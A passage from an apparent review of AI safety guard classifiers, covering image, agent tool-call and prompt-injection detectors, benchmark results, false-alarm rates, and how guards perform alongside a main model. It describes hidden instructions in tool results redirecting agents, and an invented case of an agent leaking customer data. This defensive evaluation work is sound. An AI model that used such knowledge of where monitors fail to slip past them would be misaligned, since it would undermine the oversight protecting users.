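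A guard can miss harm in a picture for three reasons. It may misread the picture, which calls for a better encoder or more varied training images. The harm or the type of input may fall outside the guard's declared coverage, so another guard or policy is needed. Or the harmful meaning may arise only from the picture and the text together, which requires a guard that can connect the two.

### Misread pictures: UnsafeBench

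*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers on 10,146 pictures, about half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. The researchers labelled the pictures themselves under 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. They agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), so even an excellent classifier would have disagreed with some of the labels.

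The best classifier was GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI, with an F1 of 70.9. About 40% of the pictures were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every picture would have an F1 of about 57. The other two general models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, scored slightly below that.

Hateful pictures were among the hardest to classify. Q16, a small classifier, caught 69% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless pictures in that category. GPT-4V caught 86% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, some of which showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols, such as a tattooed swastika. Both classifiers were declared to cover hate, so these misses were failures to recognise what a picture showed.

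AI-generated pictures mainly lowered the scores of classifiers trained on photos. On sexual content, NSFW_Detector's F1 fell from 78 on real pictures to 68 on AI-generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 65 to 60. The F1 of MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated pictures, rose from 69 to 82. GPT-4V's overall score barely changed.

To find out what confused the classifiers, Qu and colleagues took 17 unsafe photos that the classifiers had recognised and made 153 variations, some in the style of an oil painting and others split into a grid. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but it shows that a change of style can stop a classifier from recognising unsafe content.

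UnsafeBench predates most of the guards in the table above and tested none of them. It shows how image classifiers fail, but not how often current guards fail.

### Harms and inputs outside a guard's coverage

Wang and colleagues tested ten multimodal guards, including four from the table, in a paper promoting their own guard, SafeAtlas Guard. They report only F1 scores. HarmImageTest and LlavaGuard's test set appear to contain images without a user's question. The last column is an average over four text-only tests.

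| Guard | BeaverTails-V | SPA-VL | VLGuard | HarmImageTest | LlavaGuard's test set | Answers (two tests) | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 37.9 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 71.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.5 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 64.8 | 59.3 | 36.7 | 65.7 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 67.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 | 43.0 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
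| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 86.9 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 77.7 | 83.7 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of zero in two of the tests, which means it caught no harmful images in them. Meta warns against using either of its guards on images alone, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the guards do their intended job. The scores matter to an operator who overlooks the warning and uses one of the guards to screen uploaded photos.

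Llama Guard 4 also does poorly on the kind of input it was built for. Wang and colleagues say every request in BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL is unsafe. If that was also true of the requests they tested, the formula used above for RTP-LX gives Llama Guard 4 a recall of about 27% on BeaverTails-V and 43% on SPA-VL, compared with 68% and 65% for Nemotron 3.5. Llama Guard 4 also missed two-thirds of the harmful English text in the Domyn study, so its poor results are not limited to images.

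The comparison gives SafeAtlas Guard an advantage. Wang and colleagues set its threshold using validation data, from the benchmark itself where available, but rivals that return only "safe" or "unsafe" have no threshold to set. This could explain part of its lead over Nemotron 3.5, but is unlikely to explain Llama Guard 4's deficit of about 35 points. Their VLGuard score for Nemotron 3.5 is also close to the 90 that NVIDIA reports.

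In NVIDIA's own tests, Nemotron 3.5 missed 45% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench, which contains only unsafe requests (an accuracy of 55%). NVIDIA also estimated false alarm rates of 3%, 6% and 0.1% on three sets of ordinary academic questions, documents and diagrams. Few of those pictures look dangerous, so the rates may be higher for medical photos or news pictures of war.

Another possible reason for Nemotron 3.5's weaker scores on images alone is that its human-labelled training data probably contains few of the images an operator would most want to block. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip very graphic images for their own protection.

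The detailed figures for ShieldGemma 2 come from Google, and Wang and colleagues left the guard out of their comparison. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports tests of ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard on about 500 synthetic images for each type of harm. In the violence test, 32% of the images were violent. ShieldGemma 2 caught 90% of them with a precision of 80%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the non-violent images. LlavaGuard caught all the violent images, but its precision of 37% implies that it wrongly flagged about 81% of the non-violent ones.

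LlavaGuard's rate is probably too high to reflect its accuracy alone, because its policy covers more than violence and it may have flagged non-violent images for other reasons. Google also tested this rival on images from the same process that supplied its own guard's synthetic training data. *LlavaGuard* (2024), the developers' own paper, reports that the model's safety ratings agreed with people's in 88% of cases.

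### When the text gives the answer away

*VLSBench* (2024) found that the text alone reveals the harm in many image-and-text safety tests. Models trained only on text examples to refuse unsafe requests did well on these tests without having to connect the text with the picture. A good score on a test with pictures therefore doesn't necessarily show that a guard can use them.

Results from Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, suggest that the same problem affects tests of guards. The researchers, who were promoting their own guard, presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. In a supplementary experiment, they used 500 sets, each with a picture, a harmful question and an AI answer. Half of the answers were safe and half were harmful. Guards that can't process images received only the text.

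Xiang and colleagues report accuracy and F1, but the even split makes it possible to calculate recall and false-positive rates. Llama Guard 4's accuracy of 73.6% means 132 errors. With an F1 of 0.777, the number of harmful answers it caught is

$$\text{Caught} = \frac{F1 \times \text{errors}}{2\,(1 - F1)} = \frac{0.777 \times 132}{2 \times 0.223} \approx 230$$

It therefore missed 20 harmful answers, and the other 112 errors were false alarms. The table gives the same calculation for other guards.

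| Guard | Accepts images | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Yes | 98 | 67 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | 92 | 45 |
| GuardTrace-VL | Yes | 80 | 10 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Yes | 58 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 96 | 50 |
| ReasoningShield 3B | No | 67 | 6 |
| WildGuard | No | 57 | 4 |

WildGuard did as well without the picture as GuardReasoner-VL with it, and Qwen3Guard's results were close to Llama Guard 4's. The text evidently contained most of the information needed. It is unclear whether the two Llama Guards received the pictures, because the supplement to *GuardTrace-VL* lists both as able to process images but also gives "LLaMA-Guard" as an example of a text-only model.

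The high false-positive rates of both Llama Guards and Qwen3Guard are consistent with what Lek and colleagues found in text: some guards flag a safe answer because the request was unsafe. Every question in this test was harmful, so a guard that classified the question instead of the answer would have flagged all 250 safe answers. The false-positive rates would be lower in a product where most questions are harmless.

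Like TRACE, the main GuardTrace-VL test covers a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In one example, the picture shows a locked electrical distribution box. The model's reasoning contains instructions for bypassing the lock, but its final answer recommends calling a professional. A guard that checks only the answer misses the instructions, and one that checks the reasoning without the picture may not detect that access to the box is restricted.

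The test has 2,000 items, 46% of them safe, and three experts checked every label. GuardTrace-VL reached an F1 of 93.1, which its developers report is 13.5% higher than the best earlier multimodal method. But half of the items come from the same sources as its training data, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier guards were built to check only questions and answers. The lead is therefore stronger evidence that training a guard for this task helps than that GuardTrace-VL is better with images in general.

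Harm that arises only from combining an image with text has received less testing. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from another guard developer, limits this category to pairs in which the image and the text are each safe alone. By its count, six common benchmarks, including VLGuard, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, contain no such pairs. Its own benchmark includes them, along with pairs in which either the image or the text is openly harmful.

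Some requests are harmful only when the image and text are combined. Independent testers could measure how often a guard misses them by collecting image-and-text pairs in which people judged each half harmless, then running the guard on the text, the image and both together. Without such a test, a high score on image-and-text requests could mostly reflect how well the guard classifies text.

### Audio and video

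None of the guards in the coverage table accepts audio or video. Operators can instead screen a transcript or, if the guard accepts images, individual frames. A transcript includes the words of a spoken threat but not the tone of voice or other sounds, and single frames can miss an action that takes several seconds.

Research groups have built most of the guards for these formats. SafeWatch, with 8 billion parameters, judges video against a written policy, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard for text, images, video and audio. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, includes both as baselines, along with PerceptGuard, Nemotron 3.5 and Shieldstral. On tasks that combine text and video, Nemotron 3.5 and Shieldstral received only the text, so their scores on those tasks don't measure how well they detect harm in the video.

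There are no established independent figures for the recall or false-positive rates of any of the main released guards on audio or video. There is also no measurement of how much harmful content an operator would miss by screening transcripts and video frames instead.

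## Tool calls and the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by searching files, sending emails or making payments. Each request to a tool is a tool call, and the full record of a run (instructions, calls, results and replies) is a trajectory. A harmful call may contain no alarming words, so a guard trained on chat messages has little evidence for flagging it.

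### What a guard has to read

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to send the March sales summary to Priya, and the agent does the following (an invented example).

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the contacts for "Priya" | Two matches: a colleague in finance and an employee of a supplier |
| 2 | Searches the files for "March sales" | A one-page summary and a full export with customers' home addresses |
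| 3 | Creates a link to the full export | A link that anyone can open |
| 4 | Emails the link to the supplier's employee | "Sent" |
| 5 | Replies "Done, Priya has the March figures" | – |

A guard that reads only the reply gets a harmless sentence. The email in step 4 also looks ordinary by itself, because the user asked for a message to Priya. To recognise the leak, the guard needs the request, the search results from steps 1 and 2, and the result of step 3. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard, lists similar material as necessary to judge such runs: the available tools, the intermediate calls, the results and the agent's final behaviour.

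An earlier message can also change the meaning of a harmless-looking action. In one test run, a user asks for seven sentences whose first letters spell an insult, then has the agent email them to someone. On its own, the email reads like a set of uplifting thoughts.

Most tests of whole runs count a run as unsafe if any step was unsafe. If someone attacks the agent and the agent refuses, the run counts as safe. *RePolicy* (2026), for example, instructs its general models that a malicious request or hidden instruction is not enough to make a run unsafe. If a guard flags such a run because of the malicious text, the test counts the flag as an error, although many operators would welcome the warning.

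A guard that checks each call before the tool runs could have stopped the email in step 4, while one that reads the finished run can only report the leak. But checking every call gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 37% of runs with nine harmless calls.

### AgentDoG and the two versions of ATBench

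In January 2026, Liu, Ren and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory introduced a guard for whole runs and compared it with other models (*AgentDoG*). One of their tests, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs in which language models simulated the user, the agent and the tools.

Three months later, a team from the same laboratory published a harder version in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), with 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs. The table compares the two versions. Its false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision. The later results for NemoGuard and AgentDoG 1.5 come from *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the report on AgentDoG's successor.

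| Model | Recall, 500 runs (%) | False positives, 500 runs (%) | Recall, 1,000 runs (%) | False positives, 1,000 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 97.6 | 18 | 79.3 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general model) | 52.0 | 1 | 71.0 | 18 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 95.6 | 10 | 88.9 | 61 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | – | – | 80.3 | 35 |
| PolyGuard | 87.6 | 40 | – | – |
| NVIDIA NemoGuard | 41.2 | 41 | 41.6 | 42 |
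| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4 | 0 | 30.9 | 17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.8 | 1 | – | – |

The low recall of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard in the January test is weak evidence that they can't judge actions. Liu, Ren and colleagues gave both guards the whole run, but used the guards' standard templates, which limit the assessment to the last message. In the invented example, passing "Done, Priya has the March figures" would have followed the template but counted as a miss. *RePolicy* avoids this problem by presenting the whole run to Llama Guard 4 as a single user message.

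ShieldGemma's result means even less. Many runs exceeded its input limit of 8,192 tokens, so the team split each run into turns. The guard labeled every turn, but the team counted only the labels on the agent's responses to the user, not those on what the agent did after a tool result. Steps 2 to 5 of the invented run all follow a tool result, so flagging them would not have changed the result.

PolyGuard had the highest recall of any chat guard in the test, at 87.6%, but it also flagged 40% of the safe runs. NemoGuard flagged safe and unsafe runs equally often, so it was no better than guessing.

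GPT-5.2 had an advantage because it helped to label the data. Four general models voted on each of the 500 runs, and all four agreed on 273. Human annotators checked a fifth of those and reviewed all of the other 227. If GPT-5.2 repeated its earlier verdicts in the test, it got all 273 unanimous runs right by definition. Its 450 correct answers would then include 177 of the 227 disputed runs (78%), which is still a good result. Helping with the labels didn't guarantee a high score, since QwQ, another of the four models, was only 63% accurate.

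AgentDoG had a different advantage on ATBench, because its training data came from the same pipeline as the benchmark. The two used separate sets of tools, however. AgentDoG's accuracy was 92.8% on ATBench but 80.4% on ASSE-Safety, a benchmark built by other researchers, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.5%.

The longer ATBench is a stricter test of the job AgentDoG was built for. Its runs average about 3,950 tokens instead of 1,520, and in some, a risk planted early takes effect several turns later. Five reviewers audited every label and changed only five of the safe/unsafe verdicts. AgentDoG's accuracy fell to 64.0% because it flagged 61% of the safe runs. A company using it to select runs for human review would send reviewers most of its harmless runs.

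GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%, perhaps partly because it lost its advantage as a labeller. But the main cause is probably that the new runs are harder, since accuracy fell even more, from 84.6% to 59.2%, for Qwen3-235B, a general model that had no part in the January labelling.

### Judging one action at a time

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on both whole runs and single actions. The team also includes researchers from the Shanghai laboratory, so its only obvious reason to make AgentDoG look bad would be to promote its own newer guard.

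AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter version averaged 74.1% accuracy on whole runs and 52.5% on single actions. Its accuracy on whole runs varied widely, from 88.7% on R-Judge (an older set of short runs) to 71.7% on ASSE-Security and 61.9% on ATBench, which has longer runs.

On single actions, AgentDoG flagged 98.8% of the unsafe ones but also 73.5% of the safe ones. If it blocked every action it flagged, an agent would have about a 0.5% chance of completing four harmless calls without an interruption ($0.265^4$). AgentDoG's developers trained it to judge finished runs, so this is a poor use of the guard rather than a failure at its intended job. Its result on 100 runs from an NVIDIA dataset is more damaging because these were complete runs with labels that people had checked. AgentDoG classified 57 correctly, and flagging every run would have got 50 right.

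The two sets of single actions in the table come from *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced TS-Guard, a guard that checks each call before the tool runs. TS-Guard first decides whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action is linked to an attack by a third party, and then judges the call. In one set, the danger comes mostly from instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and in the other it comes mostly from the user's request. Each cell gives accuracy and then F1.

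| Model | Hidden instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 95.7 / 93.0 | 73.8 / 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 93.9 / 90.3 | 68.8 / 76.4 |
| TS-Guard | 91.7 / 83.5 | 76.2 / 76.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.0 / 26.1 | 82.2 / 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 71.1 / 0.0 | 80.0 / 77.3 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 53.7 / 55.6 | 51.2 / 66.6 |

Llama Guard 3 was the most accurate model in the comparison when the request itself was harmful, ahead of GPT-5.4 and every guard built for agents. Meta trained it to recognise harmful requests, and that skill carries over to agents. But it missed most of the unsafe actions that resulted from hidden instructions, and Qwen3Guard missed all of them. Neither guard's policy covers an agent that sends a polite email to the wrong person because it followed instructions on a web page. An operator can therefore keep a chat guard for screening requests to an agent,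 but needs another check on what the agent does with the material it reads.

False alarms on single actions can stop an agent from completing most harmless tasks. ShieldAgent, another guard built for agents, flagged 58% of the safe actions. Zheng and colleagues also let it block a working agent's actions on AgentHarm, a test with both harmful and harmless tasks. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.9% to 18.7%.

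### TraceSafe: twelve kinds of unsafe or faulty call

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Taiwanese security company CyCraft and National Taiwan University, tested 13 general models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 runs. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had completed its task correctly, then used software to introduce one of 12 risks at a chosen step and cut off the rest of the run. This method gives precise labels without relying on a model's judgement of what is unsafe. The risks include hidden instructions, leaked personal data, calls to tools that don't exist and calls to outdated versions of a tool.

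The paper's average detection rate for unsafe runs appears to include harmless runs, which inflates the rate for guards that rarely flag anything. The paper reports 10.7% for Qwen3Guard 8B, but the guard's rates for the 12 risks average 3.9%. The table therefore uses averages calculated from the 12 rates. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe runs caught, then the percentage of harmless runs wrongly flagged.

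| Model | Safe or unsafe? | Safe or unsafe, with a list of risks | Choice of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 / 2 | 18 / 4 | – |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 7 / 1 | 30 / 14 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4 / 1 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 53 / 35 | 70 / 43 | 54 / 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 73 / 61 | 92 / 79 | 73 / 58 |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | 92 / 83 | 65 / 50 | 10 / 13 |
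| Qwen3-14B (general) | 88 / 86 | 92 / 90 | 83 / 16 |

The first column doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that general models consistently outperform specialised guards. The general models caught far more unsafe runs, but mostly by flagging nearly everything. Recall minus the false-positive rate is 11 points for Llama Guard 3, a specialised guard, compared with 12 for Gemini 3 Flash, 9 for GPT-5 mini and 2 for Qwen3-14B.

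A clear lead appeared only when the models had to choose between "harmless" and four named groups of risk. Qwen3-14B then put 83% of the unsafe runs in the right group and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. The released guards couldn't be tested this way because their output formats are fixed. Operators who use a general model to monitor an agent should probably have it identify the kind of problem rather than judge whether the run is safe.

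Some misses shouldn't count as guard errors, because the risks fall outside the guards' content policies. Llama Guard 3 caught every run that leaked the user's personal data, a privacy risk that Meta's policy covers. It caught about 2% of the runs with hidden instructions in a tool's result, which the policy doesn't cover. Several of the 12 risks, such as a missing data type in a tool's description, are software faults that wouldn't count as harmful under any content policy.

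IBM designed Granite Guardian to detect faulty tool calls as well as harmful text, but it caught only 2% of the calls to invented tools and none of the calls with invented values. When given a list of risks, it still caught only about 5% of each. The general wording of the question may not have activated its check for faulty calls, so a test using IBM's own instructions for that check could give a better result.

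Chen and colleagues compared models' scores on this task with their scores on other benchmarks to find out what makes a model good at it. The correlation was 0.79 (0.80 in one passage) with a test of finding errors in text generated from structured data, 0.63 with a coding benchmark, and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that the main obstacle is reading structured data such as JSON, the format of most tool calls.

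The conclusion is plausible but rests on few models. If the comparison included all 13 general models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the strongest correlation and from about −0.5 to 0.6 for jailbreak resistance. The test with the strongest correlation also resembles TraceSafe in that models must spot errors, so the shared skill may be checking for inconsistencies rather than reading JSON. The jailbreak test measures whether a model itself refuses harmful requests, not whether it recognises them in another agent's run.

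### Detectors for hidden instructions

Some developers publish small classifiers that detect only prompt injection. Mozilla.ai tested ten of them in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, using 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables with hidden instructions. The developers had mostly built these detectors to catch attacks in a user's own message, not instructions hidden in other documents.

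PIGuard did best overall, with an F1 of 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables. Sentinel scored 0.87 on emails but 0.03 on tables. An operator who chose Sentinel for its email score would have had almost no protection for an agent that reads spreadsheets.

Both tests used the same 11,248 ordinary chat prompts as harmless items. PIGuard's recall and precision on emails imply that it flagged roughly 2,870 of these prompts (26%). The table gives the same calculation for other detectors.

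| Detector | Recall, emails (%) | Recall, tables (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| PIGuard | 96 | 94 | 26 |
| Sentinel | 82 | 2 | 6–7 |
| Pangolin | 67 | 77 | 32 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58 | 4 | 24–25 |
| Harm Guard | 46 | 9 | 1 |

PIGuard's false-positive rate of 26% doesn't fit Mozilla.ai's description of it as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. If the rate were the same for harmless emails, an agent that read ten of them would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

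The rate for harmless emails could be much higher or lower, because every email and table in the test carried an attack and every harmless item was a chat prompt. A detector that flagged anything laid out as a table would have had perfect recall on the tables without recognising any hidden instructions. Fomin found this shortcut in pooled datasets. A better test would use the same emails and tables with and without the hidden instructions.

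The Mozilla.ai team also used FlowJudge and Glider, the two scoring models from its Farsi study, to judge whether 13,054 tool calls were correct, meaning that each call used an existing function, suited the request and contained enough information. Without examples, FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09 and Glider 0.38. Three worked examples raised FlowJudge's F1 to 0.50. When Glider was given examples, it judged those instead of the calls.

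The precision figures are strangely low. By the team's description, at least three-quarters of the calls were faulty, so flagging calls at random would give a precision of 75% or more, but Glider's was 45%. Either the judges did worse than chance or the team measured precision at finding correct calls instead of faulty ones.

FlowJudge's inconsistency is a stronger reason not to use it for this task. Over three runs on the same data, its verdicts agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 to 0.27). It marked down one correct call about a traffic violation for missing details, after stating in the same explanation that the call met all three criteria. These judges apply whatever criteria the user writes and had no training on function calls. The test shows that a flexible judge can't simply be used for this task as is, but it doesn't measure how well a guard trained for the task would do.

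### Required actions that an agent leaves out

In the invented run, the agent also left open a public link to customers' addresses. A careful agent would have deleted the link even if it had sent the right file to the right person. No call in the record shows this mistake, because the agent never made the call to delete it.

In October 2026, Feng, Zhang and colleagues studied how coding agents leave out required safety measures, in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature passed its tests, but the agent hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so old logins kept working. Of the GLM-5.3 runs that produced working code, another AI model labelled 57% as leaving out a required safety measure and 30% as including a forbidden action.

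The researchers then built a test from 240 real runs. Half of the runs lacked at least one required action, with 339 omissions in total, and the other half lacked none. Models had to list the missing actions. The last two columns show the percentage of runs for which a model listed any action as missing.

| Model | Omissions found (%) | Runs with omissions flagged (%) | Complete runs flagged (%) |
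|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (general) | 49.0 | 93 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 47.8 | 91 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 15.3 | 65 | 27 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6 | 29 | 17 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | 1.8 | 27 | 18 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ObligationGuard 8B | 57.5 | 86 | 11 |

The three existing guards scored poorly on a task they were not designed for. The test asked for a written list of things that never happened, whereas Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard return a verdict and a category. AgentDoG 1.5 comes closer to the task because its definition of unsafe behaviour includes failing to act when necessary, but its developers also trained it to give verdicts rather than lists. Still, an operator who relied on any of these guards would get almost no warning of such omissions.

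The best general models usually noticed that something was missing but found only about half of the omissions. Averaged over five general models, recall fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the first omission's cause to 25% when more than 16 did. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that models did better on TraceSafe runs with 15 or more steps than on runs with five. TraceSafe cuts off each run at the faulty step, so the fault is always near the end, whereas a forgotten link or password can be far back in the record.

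The answer key is less certain than in a test of forbidden actions, because people can disagree about what a task requires. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the lists of omissions, and two experienced engineers corrected them. Before the engineers discussed their differences, their complete lists matched for 82% of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded each model's answers against the key. When it took the test itself, it found fewer than half of the omissions, so either the engineers changed its lists a great deal or its answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

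The researchers trained their own guard, ObligationGuard, from Qwen3-8B on 40,000 artificial runs written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The training raised the share of omissions it found from 15.3% to 57.5% and lowered false alarms. Some of that gain may come from learning GPT-5.6 Sol's criteria for an omission. But the test runs came from real agents, so the result is good evidence that developers can train small guards to look for missing actions.

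## What a guard adds in a running product

Most outside tests measure a guard alone. In a product, the guard works alongside a main model that already refuses many harmful requests, and blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm. The guard's benefit depends on how many of the model's remaining failures it catches.

### Recall and added benefit

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests and complies with 100 of them. Two guards each catch 800 of the 1,000.

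| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 900 requests the model refuses | 720 (80%) | 760 (84%) |
| Caught among the 100 requests the model answers | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |

Both guards have a recall of 80%, but guard B lets through three times as many harmful answers. If the model complies with a share $c$ of harmful requests, and the guard's recall on those particular requests is $R_c$, then

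$$\text{Share of harmful requests that succeed} = c\,(1 - R_c)$$

Guard B's pattern is realistic, because indirect wording can get a request past both the model and the guard, as Karne's experiments showed.

The failure rates of separate layers of protection can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together once in ten billion cases. Real layers are less independent than this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks, in which errors were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of layers that could be compared. Most of the correlation disappeared among prompts of similar difficulty, so the layers failed together mainly because some attacks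 were hard for all of them.

### A medical test of guard and model together

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, measured what guards add to specific models. They wrote 1,100 harmful medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and chemical weapons. They put each of three guards in front of five models, so that a query reached the model only if the guard allowed it. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained unsafe medical content, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample.

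Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries, ShieldGemma 2B blocked 98.5% and OpenAI's hosted moderation service blocked 46.0%. The table shows the percentage of queries that still led to an unsafe reply. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Main model | No guard | Llama Guard 3 1B | ShieldGemma 2B | OpenAI moderation | Unsafe replies that OpenAI's service prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
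| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 41% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 45% |

OpenAI's service blocked nearly half of the harmful queries but prevented only about a tenth of Qwen2.5's unsafe replies and none of Llama 3.1's. Qwen2.5 would have handled about 480 of the 506 blocked queries safely without the guard. The service prevented a much larger share of the unsafe replies from Mistral 7B and OpenBioLLM. Those models also answer queries that are easy to recognise as harmful, so the share of their unsafe replies that the guard prevents is close to the share of all harmful queries it blocks.

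The two released guards prevented almost all unsafe replies, but the benefit depended on how often the main model gave unsafe replies without them. Llama Guard lowered the rate of unsafe replies by about 62 percentage points for OpenBioLLM and by 1.5 for Llama 3.1. Among commercial models without a guard, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of the queries, GPT-5.5 to 4.1% and Grok 4.3 to 8.7%. Even a perfect guard would have helped GPT-5.3 even less than Llama Guard helped Llama 3.1, preventing about two unsafe replies in 1,100 queries.

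A guard that prevents few unsafe replies can still block many harmless messages. If 1% of 100,000 messages were harmful and the benchmark's rates held, Llama Guard would prevent about 15 unsafe replies from Llama 3.1 and block more than 6,000 harmless messages. With the same number of false alarms, it would prevent about 617 unsafe replies from OpenBioLLM.

### Why the guards caught so much

Both released guards did far worse in Young's test, and the subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues rated 901 of the 1,100 queries as high or critical risk, and many mention poisons, lethal doses or weapons. About 40% are framed as professional work, such as a toxicology report, and the rest ask directly or use role-play or fiction. But the queries can't be easy for every classifier, since OpenAI's service missed more than half.

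The harmless questions may also have been unusually easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. All 1,000 came from a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam, whose questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. They look quite different from a request for an untraceable poison. Questions from working clinicians can look much more like harmful ones. Llama Guard wrongly blocked a question asking which drugs control breathing distress in dying patients.

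The paper's figures also conflict. Its main text gives false-positive rates of 7.4% for Llama Guard and 5.3% for ShieldGemma, while its appendix gives 6.4% and 1.3%. It lists ShieldGemma's recall as 98.5% next to a count of 1,044 out of 1,100, which is 94.9%. The discrepancies are too small to bring the guards' recall near the levels in other tests, but they make it unclear which guard is better for medical use. The results are good evidence that small guards can stop many dangerous medical requests, but weak evidence that they let ordinary clinical questions through.

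### Helpful answers that blocking removes

Li and colleagues also scored replies for "safe helpfulness", meaning that they avoid dangerous details but still offer useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Llama 3.1 scored 96.2 out of 100 without a guard and 1.3 with either released guard. Its score fell to 50.8 with OpenAI's service, even though the service prevented none of its unsafe replies. The researchers conclude that guards often achieve safety by mechanical blocking and that high recall doesn't guarantee clinically useful behaviour.

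The drop to 1.3 follows almost entirely from the scoring rule. A blocked query gets a standard refusal, which scores zero, so a guard that blocks 98.6% of the queries can't score above 1.4. The measure covers only the harmful queries, so it doesn't show how much help people with ordinary medical questions would lose.

Blocking the main model's answer matters more for some users than for others. Nothing of value is lost when the guard blocks someone who wants to poison a relative undetected. But a person who asks about a lethal dose for themselves sees a generic refusal, when the main model might have replied carefully and offered crisis support.

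Operators can avoid some of this loss. For example, a product could show a helpline number when Llama Guard returns its self-harm category code. Screening the model's answers instead of the requests would let more safe replies through, although WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often flag safe answers to unsafe requests. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) proposes having the guard give the main model brief safety advice instead of blocking the request. Its developers report fewer unnecessary refusals and little delay. This approach relies on the main model to follow the advice, so it may offer less protection for a model that rarely refuses.

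### Human review of uncertain items

A product can also send doubtful cases to people. In *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology simulated this with about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The models were wrong on 26% of the items on average. When Hu set aside the half that each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest was 15%.

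These averages come from six general-purpose language models, not from guards. The 15% error rate covers only the decisions left to the models, and nobody reviewed the half of the items that Hu set aside. If reviewers judged that half perfectly, the overall error rate would be about 8%. If they got a tenth of those items wrong, it would be about 13%.

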